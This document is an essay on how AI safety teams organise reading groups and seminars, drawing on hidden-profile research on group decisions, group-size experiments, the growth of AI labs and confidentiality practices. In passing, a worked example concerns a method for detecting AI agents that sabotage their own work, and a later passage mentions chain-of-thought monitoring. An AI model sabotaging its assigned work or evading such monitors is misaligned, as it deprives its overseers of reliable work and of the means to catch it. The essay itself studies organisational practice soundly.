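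All of these ratings came from people who chose to fill in a survey, and the seminar ratings came only from people who chose to attend. Someone who found the first two talks useless could stop going and never rate the third. Scholars rated their own understanding of the major alignment organisations' agendas 1.9 points higher out of 10 after the winter programme than before it. But they had also spent ten weeks with mentors and dozens of other researchers, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the discussion groups.

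### A decision that depends on what each person knows

A session can also improve a decision without making anyone more skilled, because one person may know a fact that the others need. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) explains that in 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus set out to show that groups may hold all the information they need between them and still fail to combine it. Psychologists now call such a situation a hidden profile.

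For example, three safety researchers are deciding whether to base their next project on a published method for catching AI agents that sabotage their own work. All three have read the paper, so they know that the method caught 90 per cent of the sabotage in the original tests and is cheap to run. Each also knows of a problem with it that the other two have not heard of.

| Researcher | Points in favour that everyone knows | Problem that only this person knows | Count before the meeting |
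|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | High detection rate; low cost | The code crashes on tasks that take longer than an hour | 2 for, 1 against |
| Statistician | High detection rate; low cost | Some of the test cases were also in the training data | 2 for, 1 against |
| New recruit | High detection rate; low cost | The method can't read the logs of the agents this team studies | 2 for, 1 against |

If every point carries the same weight, all three researchers arrive in favour of the method and would vote for it unanimously. Together, however, they know three points against it and only two for it, so they should reject it. If only the engineer speaks up, the outcome doesn't change, because the other two are now undecided, with two points on each side, and the engineer is still in favour. All three problems have to be mentioned before everyone can see that the method is a bad choice. *Group decisions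 based on confidence weighted majority voting* uses the same arithmetic in a criminal case, where two incriminating facts are known to everyone and three exonerating facts are each known to one person.

A meeting can fail even if nobody is timid or stubborn. Suppose each of three researchers has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any particular point they know, whatever the others do. A point that all three know will come up 78 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a point that only one of them knows will come up 40 per cent of the time. If each knows a different problem, all three problems will come up in only 6 per cent of meetings (0.4³). If the discussion lead asks each person directly what they know that isn't in the paper, and this doubles the chance to 80 per cent, all three will come up in 51 per cent of meetings (0.8³).

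*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) describes Stasser and Titus's finding that groups spend more time discussing information everyone already has than facts only one member knows. Discussion often just strengthens the preferences people came in with.

Most of the experiments involve hiring. In an example from *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, one candidate has six good points and three bad ones, and a rival has three good points and six bad ones. But each of the three judges sees all of the better candidate's bad points and only two of the good ones, so each prefers the rival.

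In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a meta-analysis. Groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among members than when every member had all of it, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later study of group decisions. Groups also decided better when members pooled more of the information that only one of them had. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*, give the correlation as 0.56, so differences in pooling accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in decision quality. The correlation with how far the discussion concentrated on this information was only 0.25, or about 6 per cent of the variation. Mentioning each fact at all apparently matters more than dwelling on it.

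The correlation is high partly because experimenters design a hidden profile so that the right answer depends on facts that only one person knows. Most decisions in a research team probably don't have that structure. But Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of nearly 4,800 groups, including some without a hidden profile, and found that sharing information correlated with better performance in every type of task they compared.

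A safety team also differs from a group in a laboratory experiment because its members know each other, they care about the answer, and nobody has arranged for one option to be correct. Caring doesn't seem to be enough by itself, though. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, members wanted the same thing and earned money for a good choice, but groups still chose the worse option most of the time. Colleagues who know each other may do better if they have some idea of who knows what. In one experiment that Nicholson and colleagues review, making this clear to the group improved both how well members shared information and the decision they made.

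### Facts before opinions

Sharing every fact solves only part of the problem. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people incomplete information about a hiring decision, then had them read the record of a discussion that revealed all the facts. Although participants then had all the facts and no group to please, they hardly ever found the best candidate. They tended to give more weight to information that fitted their initial preference. Nicholson and colleagues cite another team's estimate that this tendency alone would make almost half of groups fail even if they shared all their information.

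Groups can make better decisions when members share facts before preferences. In an experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, people solved the problem 61 per cent of the time when they heard nothing about the other members' preferences and 28 per cent of the time when they did, even if one of those members preferred the right option. Among face-to-face groups, 40 per cent of those that exchanged facts first succeeded, compared with 7 per cent of those that started with preferences.

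This is a strong reason not to open a reading group by asking who liked the paper. The lead could first ask what each person knows about the method, the data or earlier attempts, and leave opinions of the paper until the end. At a work-in-progress meeting, the presenter could show the graph before saying what they think it means. Even so, 60 per cent of the groups that put facts first got the wrong answer.

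Nicholson and colleagues also review experiments on organised disagreement, which are relevant to the role-playing formats that some reading groups use. When experimenters told each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate, the groups shared more unique information but their decisions were no better. Groups with a minority who really disagreed exchanged more information and also made better choices.

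In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, who deliberately argues against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The paper recommends the technique only for teams that already have a strong habit of constructive criticism, and suggests the benefit may shrink when the best option is better hidden. So a safety team that randomly assigns someone to attack each paper may find more flaws, but the organiser should probably make sure the same person doesn't get the job every week.

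Nicholson and colleagues tested a gentler method, related to an exercise called a premortem. Group members imagined that their decision had gone badly wrong, listed possible reasons, and thought about how to prevent them. Groups that did this exchanged information better and made better decisions in a hiring task. A research team could do the same in ten minutes at the end of a work-in-progress meeting by imagining that the project has produced nothing after six months. This lets a junior colleague mention a serious weakness without opposing the project.

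If a team has a panel of AI agents discuss the paper instead, the panel may fail in many of the same ways as a human group. Li, Naito and Shirado adapted the hidden-profile task for groups of language models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). Their test, HiddenBench, has 65 tasks in which each agent receives the shared information and a private clue. Groups of models reproduce many of the human failures, according to *Consilience* (2026), a paper on how to improve communication between agents. A panel would also lack anything the researchers know but have never written down.

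### Does shared reading make a team think alike?

If ten colleagues all read the same weekly paper, they could end up with the same blind spots. The hidden-profile experiments support part of this worry. Every text a team reads together adds to the facts everyone knows, and groups already spend too much time discussing those.

Repetition and approval can make this worse. Nicholson and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to abandon the inferior option when their group didn't repeat shared information. In another, people thought more highly of a partner who mentioned facts that supported their own preference, and positive feedback on such facts led to more discussion of the same kind. A team could drift into agreement this way even if its members enjoy the meetings and rate them highly.

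The usual reply is that common knowledge makes disagreement more precise. If one researcher says that monitoring a model's chain of thought works and another says that it doesn't, they may have read different papers, one about hard tasks and one about easy tasks. Once they have both read both papers, any remaining disagreement is about how to interpret the evidence, and they may be able to design an experiment to settle it. DeepMind's alignment team did something similar in 2022 when it surveyed its members' opinions of Yudkowsky's arguments, but a single survey can't show whether discussion had brought those opinions closer together or pushed them apart.

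Both sides have a point, because reading the same text helps people argue about it but doesn't bring in outside evidence. A group's habits probably matter more than how much reading its members share. In another experiment described by Nicholson and colleagues, groups that valued independent, critical thinking did better on a hidden-profile task than groups that valued consensus. The worry about conformity is therefore fairly weak when a team reads one paper together, and stronger when almost everything its members read comes from the same list.

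An easy precaution is to have everyone read the main paper and bring one relevant fact from elsewhere, such as a failed replication, a result from their own project or a finding from another field. Members could write the fact down before the meeting so that they don't drop it when the conversation moves on. Writing down a verdict in advance is riskier. It protects a quiet person's opinion from the group's influence, but it may also make them more attached to their first impression, and that kind of attachment stopped people from finding the best candidate in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment.

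### What the sessions would have to achieve to pay for themselves

If ten researchers each spend an hour reading and an hour in the meeting, one session takes 20 hours of staff time. Over 45 weekly sessions, that is 900 hours, or about half a working year for one person.

The cost of those hours depends on who attends. MATS asked its participants how large a grant they would need in place of their meetings with a research manager, and how many productive hours the meetings had gained them. The answers from those who reported a gain imply that scholars valued an hour at $160 on average and mentors at $690. At those rates, one session costs $3,200 for ten scholars or $13,800 for ten mentors. These figures are very rough, and the scholars' stipend was only $30 an hour, but the cost of senior staff's time could make a team hesitate to invite all of them every week.

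Suppose a typical doomed project occupies two people for three months, or 1,040 hours (2 × 13 weeks × 40 hours). If the reading group's only benefit is stopping such projects before they begin, it breaks even by stopping one every 52 sessions (1,040 ÷ 20), or slightly less than one a year. If it usually catches them halfway through, it saves only 520 hours each time and has to catch one every 26 sessions.

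The result depends heavily on how much time the reading adds. If the members would have read half of the papers anyway, each session adds an average of only 15 hours of work across the group, and one early rescue in 69 sessions is enough. If each session takes half a day, as the MATS scholar complained, ten people use 40 hours and the group needs one early rescue in every 26 sessions. The calculation leaves out the value of training new staff and finding new ideas. It also leaves out the risk that colleagues will talk a presenter out of a good project, which could set the team back far more than the hours spent in the meeting.

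A modest reading group could plausibly meet this standard, but a written summary is a strong alternative. One member could spend four hours reading and summarising a paper, and the other nine could each read the summary in 15 minutes, for a total of just over six hours. The meeting uses almost 14 more hours of members' time. Those extra hours are easiest to justify for papers that touch on the team's own experiments, because members are most likely to know something important about them that isn't in the text.

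## What changes when a team grows past a few dozen people?

A weekly meeting that works well for eight people will give each of them fewer chances to present as the team grows, even if its format stays the same. Suppose a team holds 46 one-hour sessions a year, with one presenter each. In a team of 8, each person presents 5.75 times a year on average. In a team of 40, that falls to about 1.15 times a year, and in a team of 120, to about once every 2.6 years.

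As a team grows, each person's talking time shrinks proportionally. The number of pairs of colleagues, which is n(n − 1)/2 in a team of n people, grows much faster than the team does.

| Team size | Presentations per person per year | Minutes each, if all share an hour equally | Pairs of colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.75 | 7.5 | 28 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 3 | 190 |
| 40 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 780 |
| 120 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 7,140 |

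The long wait matters most for unfinished work. In a team of 40, a member's turn comes about every ten months, so a three-month project has only a 29 per cent chance of being under way at that point. In a team of 120, the chance is about 10 per cent. Most projects would end before colleagues could find the mistakes in them. The organiser could let urgent projects go first, but somebody would have to decide which ones are urgent.

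Private conversations can't easily make up the difference. If every pair of colleagues talked for half an hour once a quarter, each person would spend about 16 minutes a week talking in a team of 8, an hour and a half in a team of 40, and more than four and a half hours in a team of 120.

Dividing the team into smaller groups shortens the wait between turns to present. If 120 people form twelve weekly groups of ten, each person presents 4.6 times a year. But each person then sees only one session in twelve, and two colleagues picked at random have less than an 8 per cent chance (9 ÷ 119) of being in the same group.

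### An experiment with groups of five and ten

Group size also affects how people talk to each other. Fay, Garrod and Carletta (2000), in *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue*, randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Everyone read about a journalism student on the border between a first-class and an upper-second-class degree. An examiner had discovered that his final-year thesis copied the work of a little-known American writer.

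The students privately ranked 13 issues, such as the extent of the plagiarism and Martin's reasons for cheating, by their importance to the case. Each group then sat round a table for about 20 minutes and, acting as a university committee, discussed how to deal with cases like this. Afterwards the students separated and ranked the same issues again, this time by their importance in what the group had said and agreed.

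The researchers measured influence by how closely two people's final rankings matched, after allowing for how closely they had matched at the start. They compared the influence of the colleagues with whom a person had exchanged consecutive turns most often and least often. In the groups of ten, they could make this comparison only for the five most talkative members, because the others spoke too little. They also compared the influence of the group's most talkative member with that of its fifth most talkative.

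In groups of five, people agreed most with those they had talked to directly, and the most talkative member had no special influence. In groups of ten, people agreed more with the most talkative member, regardless of whom they had talked to. Fay and colleagues concluded that a small group holds something like a dialogue, while a large one listens to a series of monologues.

The recordings mostly support this description. Speakers in the groups of five interrupted 31 per cent of turns, compared with 25 per cent in the groups of ten, and their turns averaged 16.8 words, compared with 22. They also more often replied to the person who had just replied to them (42 per cent of the time, compared with 29). This last difference is weaker evidence, because such replies are more likely by chance when fewer people are talking, and both figures are about two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

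Fay and colleagues then played the recordings to 100 people who had not taken part, each of whom heard one discussion of each size. Listeners agreed with each other more about which issues had mattered after hearing a group of ten than after hearing a group of five. Their rankings also leaned towards those of the most talkative member in the group of ten, but not in the group of five. This is probably because people in a large group speak so that the whole room can follow, while people in a small group speak to whoever has just spoken.

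Unlike these students, members of a safety team know each other, usually have a manager in the room, and care how the discussion turns out. The experiment also gave both sizes of group about the same total time, so each member of a group of ten had half as much time to speak as a member of a smaller group. With 40 minutes, the larger groups might have kept more of the dialogue.

The experiment also didn't test whether the most talkative person was right. If that person understands the paper best, they should probably influence their colleagues, and a seminar audience expects to listen mainly to one speaker. The result is more worrying for a work-in-progress meeting, where the only person who has spotted the error may speak less than most. Fay and colleagues likewise recommend small groups when a decision should take account of a range of opinions, and large groups when the aim is to spread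 one opinion.

In *Seeing eye to eye*, Carletta, Anderson and Garrod (2002) reviewed seven years of research on small-group discussion. They argue that work groups have difficulty making decisions when something disrupts the dialogue people use to establish common ground. If so, keeping a meeting small won't always be enough, because six people on a bad video link could also end up giving speeches rather than having a discussion.

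### How fast the teams have grown

*AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post from August 2024, reports that the company's safety team grew by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent in 2024 up to that point. Together, these increases made the team about 1.9 times as large as at the start of 2023.

In reply to a reader's question about the team's size, the team said that any figure between 30 and 50 would be defensible, depending on where one draws the boundary, excluding people who work on the safety of present-day products. Working backwards from that range gives 16 to 26 members at the start of 2023. If the team had a single weekly rotation throughout, which is unknown, each member's wait between presentations would have grown from about five months to about ten.

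In early 2025 Google DeepMind guessed that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than its own. It thought OpenAI's team had "varied drastically" in size and had probably been about as large as its own before people started to leave. These are a competitor's impressions, though people in a field this small often know who works where.

The same post warns that if a team grows by more than 25 per cent in a short enough time, adding another person can make it less productive. Google DeepMind's own team had grown by 37 per cent in less than eight months of 2024. The post offers no evidence that this growth did any harm, so the warning is best treated as an experienced manager's prediction.

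The team's size in 2026 is unknown, and its boundary has become less clear. In 2024 it did much of Google's work on severe risks from the most advanced models. By July 2026, this work was being done by "a huge number of teams across Google", according to Shah and Farquhar. A seminar for their team alone would leave out many of the people who do this work.

The best growth figures for Anthropic cover the whole company. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an undated article that appears to be from late 2023, has the earliest. Huxiu's *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026), a second-hand analysis of the company's culture, gives a figure for June 2026. The most reliable figure is in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), because it comes from Anthropic's registration filing, where the company has strong legal reasons to be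 accurate. It is a better guide than Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO* (2026), which put the staff at 3,500 in October.

| Date | Anthropic's total staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the year, probably 2023 | 85 | Pasricha |
| Later that year | 300 | Pasricha |
| February 2026 | About 2,500 | Amodei, on a podcast |
| June 2026 | About 3,000 | Huxiu |
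| 30 September 2026 | About 5,300 | EconoTimes, from the filing |

Most of these people don't work on safety, and the safety teams may have grown more slowly, but the typical employee seems to be very new. *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half of Anthropic's staff have been there for less than about nine months. The headcounts suggest an even shorter time. If Anthropic had 2,500 people in February and 5,300 at the end of September, more than half of the September staff had joined in under eight months.

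OpenAI also grew quickly in the year Pasricha describes, from 375 people in February to 770. Its safety staff are harder to track because the company keeps reorganising them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving.

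A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If outsiders can't establish whether a team exists, they are unlikely to find out how many people are on it.

Interest in safety at OpenAI extends well beyond any one team. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni mention that 394 employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Many of them presumably don't work on safety, so a safety talk open to the whole company could attract far more people than a discussion can accommodate.

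### What staff have noticed

The growth figures don't show what happened to reading groups. Few employees have described how discussion changed as their company grew, and those who have mostly describe the company in general.

The most direct account of what changes as a team grows is still Calvin French-Owen's remark that rapid growth had broken OpenAI's ways of communicating, but he was not writing about a safety team's seminars.

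Vendrov (2026), in *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, recalls working at Anthropic in a junior role from October 2022 to May 2023. For at least part of that time, the company had somewhere between 85 and 300 people. He calls Anthropic today "a massive organization with many silos and secrets", but says he has very little idea what happens there now. His remark about silos is therefore an outsider's impression, unlike his first-hand memories of the smaller company.

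Anthropic's description of itself has changed less than its size. In an undated job advert, Anthropic tells applicants that it works "as a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". It also refers them to research that the team did before Anthropic existed, including GPT-3, so the text probably dates from the company's early years. The advert is an accurate record of what Anthropic wanted to be, but poor evidence that thousands of people now work as one team.

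Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI until the company fired them in October 2026. They report that staff could previously raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to. Their dispute with the company gives them an interest in this account, though they are also well placed to hear from people who still work there. They blame the firings and unclear rules, and don't mention growth as a cause. Firing three people in this way could have the same effect on a team of ten.

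The Future of Humanity Institute still filled its research meetings when it had about 40 staff, but it is unclear whether the people standing at the back got to speak.

### Splitting up

The most obvious response to growth is to split seminars and reading groups by subfield, so that interpretability researchers meet separately from people who build monitors. Everyone presents more often, and nobody has to spend ten minutes explaining terms to people from another field.

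Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both divided their researchers this way, though they may not have divided their meetings too. In early 2025 Google DeepMind organised its safety team around two themes, alignment and severe risks from frontier models. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an outside guide to the field, now lists seven groups, including one on loss of control and one on automated alignment research. If the team still had 40 people and split them evenly, each group would have five or six members, close to the size at which Fay's students held a dialogue. Anthropic has separate research teams, including one on the economic effects of AI.

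When researchers talk only to others in their own subfield, useful facts don't reach the groups that need them. Two projects at Google DeepMind depended on communication between subfields. In one, interpretability researchers worked on probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and helped build them into the company's defences against misuse. Shah and Farquhar describe this as a complex change that touched many parts of Google's systems. In the other, the interpretability researchers built AI agents that compare two versions of a model, which colleagues have used in several projects on aligning Gemini.

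Some work has crossed team boundaries, so the barriers between teams can't be very high. In 2024 the team wrote that there was no sharp line between its own work and that of Gemini Safety, a neighbouring group that trains Google's current models to behave safely. The first author of a paper on safety training was an intern in Gemini Safety at the time.

A team can make such contact more likely by exchanging visitors. If each of twelve groups invites one person from another group every week, each member of a team of 120 makes an average of 4.6 visits a year, which takes less than five hours. The visitor is also likely to know something the hosts don't, and groups in the hidden-profile experiments often failed to bring out this kind of information.

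Some researchers also belong to small groups outside their employer. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that around ten members of its safety team had supervised about 50 external researchers over the previous year, or about five each, producing about 25 papers. These projects gave members of a growing team another place to discuss unfinished work, even if the mentors met the researchers one at a time.

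### One talk for everyone

A talk series for the whole team gives everyone the same facts at the same time, but hardly anyone gets a chance to speak. For a team of 120, a one-hour talk uses 120 hours of staff time. If the team held one talk a month in addition to its twelve weekly groups, each group could present its best result once a year. The talks would take 1,440 hours of staff time a year, or about four-fifths of one person's working year.

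Amodei's fortnightly talk at Anthropic is the best-known company-wide example. It was still running in November 2026, when the Washington Post described how he leads through all-hands talks, essays and long Slack memos. The newspaper wrote that these had "established a constellation of beliefs" at the company. The passage appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

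That is roughly what we would expect from Fay's experiment when one person does most of the talking to a large audience, although people who already agreed with Amodei were also more likely to join the company. Spreading one opinion is useful for helping 5,300 people understand the company's strategy, but it would be a bad way to find out whether an experiment works.

Anthropic seems to know that one speaker isn't enough. According to Huxiu, it encourages staff to challenge its leaders openly, and it gives nearly everyone below the executives the title "member of technical staff" so that rank and speciality count for less. Huxiu also argues that the seven founders, who hold equal shares, each spread the culture in a different part of the company. There was one founder for every 43 people when Anthropic had 300 people, and one for every 757 by September 2026.

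### Recordings and written digests

Recordings let people catch up on sessions they missed, including those held before they joined. They also let a team in London watch a talk given in San Francisco overnight London time. But in a team of 120 split into twelve groups, each person misses 506 sessions a year, and watching them all would take nearly 13 working weeks. People may also say less when they know a manager can replay the discussion.

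In Fay's second experiment, outsiders could follow a group of ten better than a group of five, because the speakers in the larger group were already addressing an audience. This suggests that seminars are worth recording, while a recording of a good argument between four people who know the project may make little sense to a colleague who wasn't there. Yan's online paper club records only the walkthrough, which fits this pattern. It is unknown whether the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind record their internal sessions.

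Written digests take much less time than attending other groups' sessions. Suppose a note-taker in each of the twelve groups spends 15 minutes a week writing a summary, and everyone spends two minutes reading each of the other eleven. That takes the whole team 47 hours a week, compared with 1,320 if everyone attended those eleven sessions. Digests leave out most of the reasoning, and readers can't interrupt to ask what a graph means, but they can find out which colleague to ask.

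Several groups have used something like this. Shah's newsletter began as emails to colleagues at CHAI, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish *Circuits Updates*. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers published a series of short posts on smaller pieces of research. These last two are public, so they show only what each team was willing to share with everyone.

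Google DeepMind also uses longer documents to keep its researchers working towards the same goals. By early 2025 it was planning research from an internal draft roadmap, and Shah and Farquhar write that the published roadmaps have been "very useful for organizing our work internally". They say a major reason for producing the documents is that the team wants its many separate bets to feed into one overall approach. New employees can learn from a roadmap why a project exists, but roadmaps are less useful for finding out that a recent result was wrong.

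### Organisers and invitations

Every new group also adds organising work. If each session takes an hour to arrange, a weekly group needs 46 hours a year, which an enthusiastic volunteer can manage. Twelve groups need 552 hours, almost a third of a full-time job. A paid organiser can do this work more reliably and keep a list of who knows what across the groups. But an organiser who isn't a researcher may not realise that a dull-looking paper undermines half the team's projects, so researchers still need to choose the texts.

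Ninell did these chores for a funded summer group of newcomers, but it is unknown whether any large safety team employs someone mainly to run its seminars. The work could easily be a small part of a programme manager's or assistant's job, in which case outsiders would probably never hear of it.

The remaining option is to keep a group small by inviting only some people. Five experienced researchers can interrupt each other freely and can skip the introduction, as MIRI's veterans' workshop did. Invitation-only meetings can still be large, though. CHAI invites about 250 people to its annual workshop. It is unknown whether the safety teams at the large companies hold invitation-only discussions because of their size, and a company may also restrict a meeting for security reasons.

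An invitation-only discussion group can badly damage the rest of the team's discussions. If the five best critics hold their own meeting on Tuesdays, they may save their objections for it, and a new employee presenting on Thursday gets polite questions from everyone else. The organisers are also likely to invite people who think alike, because those conversations are the most enjoyable. A better rule might be to choose people for what they know about one project and dissolve the group when the project ends.

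### Is "a few dozen" a real threshold?

Doubling a team halves how often each person presents, whether it grows from 5 to 10 or from 60 to 120, so the arithmetic has no threshold at 24, 36 or 48 people. The team size at which each person presents once a year depends only on how many meetings the team holds. It is 46 with weekly meetings and 23 with fortnightly ones.

Conversation appears to change well before a group reaches a few dozen people. Fay and colleagues cite older research that found an interactive group ideally has about five members and that groups begin to behave differently as they approach ten. In discussions among ten or more people, the top four or five speakers do most of the talking. The experiment by Fay and colleagues compared only two sizes, so it can't show whether the change comes suddenly at seven or gradually between five and ten.

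Attendance also differs from team size. If a third of the members attend in a typical week, a team of 15 has five people in the discussion and a team of 30 has ten. This could explain why people notice a change at a few dozen even though the experiments point to a much smaller number. This is only a guess, and a team where everybody attends would notice the change at a smaller size.

Once a session has become a talk, further growth matters less. Amodei's audience roughly doubled between February and September 2026, and he apparently kept giving the same kind of talk. An employee's already tiny chance of asking a question may have halved.

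The change can still feel sudden, because the pressure to split builds slowly but the split itself happens on a particular day. If 40 people who have shared one weekly meeting for a year form four groups of ten, each person goes from presenting 1.15 times a year to 4.6 times. They can also attend only a quarter of the sessions instead of all of them, so they stop hearing what the other groups are doing.

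The speed of growth may matter as much as the size. Google DeepMind's safety team took about 20 months to grow by a factor of 1.9, while Anthropic as a whole more than doubled in under eight months. If half of a 40-person team joined in the past nine months, only 190 of its 780 pairs of colleagues (24 per cent) include no newcomers. In the other pairs, at least one person has missed the older papers and the arguments about them. Such a team would probably gain more from rereading a few of those papers with its newcomers than from splitting at any particular size.

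## How does confidentiality limit who attends and what is said?

Seminars are useful because people learn new things from them, but an organisation that guards trade secrets or dangerous findings wants each person to know only what their job requires. These aims conflict less if the organisation excludes outsiders but lets its own staff talk freely than if it also keeps secrets from them.

Most of the evidence is about projects, documents and papers. Only MIRI has described closed sessions in any detail, so any effect of confidentiality on seminars or reading groups at the companies has to be inferred.

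### MIRI's closed rooms

In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, usually a benefit to safety. Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called this policy "nondisclosed-by-default" in *2018 Update*. He argued that MIRI was in a hurry and that explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took too long.

He also worried that a discovery about alignment might help people build more powerful AI. Interval arithmetic, which calculates upper and lower bounds for a result, makes a computation more trustworthy but not faster, so publishing something similar would be safe. But probability theory eventually helped people invent machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which one its own ideas would resemble, so it preferred to wait to publish them, possibly for a very long time.

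Another of his reasons was that researchers had been avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger. MIRI had tried "closed" research rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a tedious approval process and the support of everyone present. Researchers reported that they thought more freely there and took their brainstorming further. The policy extended this to most of MIRI's work, letting people discuss an idea with colleagues first and consider later whether to publish it.

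So secrecy may improve a discussion if everyone present is allowed to hear everything. But this evidence is researchers' impressions of their own thinking, and Soares doesn't compare the ideas that came out of closed and open discussions.

He expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and raise money, and it would get less feedback from visitors and researchers elsewhere. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's work overall. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy would be useful partly because others could learn from its consequences.

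*My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, an account by a researcher who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes much stricter secrecy there. The researcher recalls learning almost nothing about colleagues' secret projects. MIRI told researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on. If people refuse to answer only when they have a secret, a refusal reveals that the secret exists, so the safest rule is that nobody asks. Researchers were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

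A work-in-progress meeting could hardly function under that rule. The executive would also struggle, because someone who works on neither of two projects may not see a useful connection between them.

The writer left before MIRI announced its policy, so the rule may have changed by then. The account is also one person's memory of a very distressing period, in a post that criticises the organisation. Still, it shows how a policy meant to let colleagues talk freely could coexist with rules that prevent them from doing so.

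Two years after the announcement, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the main undisclosed project had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he didn't blame secrecy. Outsiders couldn't determine the cause because MIRI had not published the details.

During the pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers lived and worked together in small rural groups. They found that they got feedback faster and changed direction more often, and MIRI's biggest change was to move away from the failing project. Frequent conversation in a closed group may have helped them give it up, though outside critics might have persuaded them sooner.

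*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a later EA Forum post, praises the idea of a central organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside", where the best researchers could share ideas without releasing dangerous ones. It concludes that MIRI had not lived up to its potential in this respect.

### Compartments at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that Anthropic tells only the people who need to know about each of its "compute multipliers", technical improvements that make training more efficient. A fairly large number of people could therefore leak one secret, but very few could leak them all. He said that if everyone at a company of 1,000 people knew every secret, he could guarantee that the company had both a leaker and a spy.

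He was describing training methods, not safety research, and he didn't mention seminars. An alignment researcher might never need to know about a compute multiplier. But if a work-in-progress meeting was about how a new training method affects a model's honesty, the organiser would presumably have to check who was cleared to hear about the method. By 2026, staff could freely join researchers' Slack notebooks, so either the compartments cover only a few subjects or people keep restricted results out of their notebooks.

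OpenAI has a similar practice called "information tenting". In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff could access only projects for which they had clearance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, other staff needed permission even to discuss o1, a reasoning model then codenamed Strawberry, with the people developing it. Futurism reported that OpenAI also limited where staff could discuss sensitive subjects such as new algorithms. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to a public rule about meetings.

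City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. These articles all cover the same security measures, and at least two rely on the Financial Times, so they aren't independent confirmation. The Financial Times's sources were unnamed people close to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

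In an invented example from the summer of 2024, a reading group at OpenAI discusses a paper on whether a model's chain of thought is useful for monitoring. Two of the eight members are cleared for o1 and know things about reasoning models that aren't in the paper. They can't correct a colleague who calls chain of thought useless, and if they go quiet, the others may guess why. The members who know the most are forbidden to share it, whereas everyone in the hidden-profile experiments was free to speak.

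OpenAI has reasons to worry about open discussion. In early 2023 a hacker stole conversations from an employee forum but did not get into the systems that house and build its AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI*. Spoken discussions aren't necessarily safer. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who say some staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release.

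### Rules about publishing

Google DeepMind's known restrictions limit what leaves the company. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's lead. In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs a company that builds AI for scientific research, called the change the end of an era of openness and collaboration.

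The articles don't discuss seminars, and it is unclear whether the embargo covers safety papers. DeepMind's safety team was still publishing long accounts of its work in July 2026. If the embargo applies to safety work, internal seminars would become more valuable, because colleagues in other teams could no longer just wait for the paper. A DeepMind researcher with a finished result might also have to turn down invitations from outside reading groups for half a year.

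Companies may also restrict research because it embarrasses them. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage had faced problems over research he wanted to publish while at OpenAI. It also reported that Sam Altman had earlier rebuked Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Staff who expect this reaction to a paper may also hesitate to present the same criticism to colleagues.

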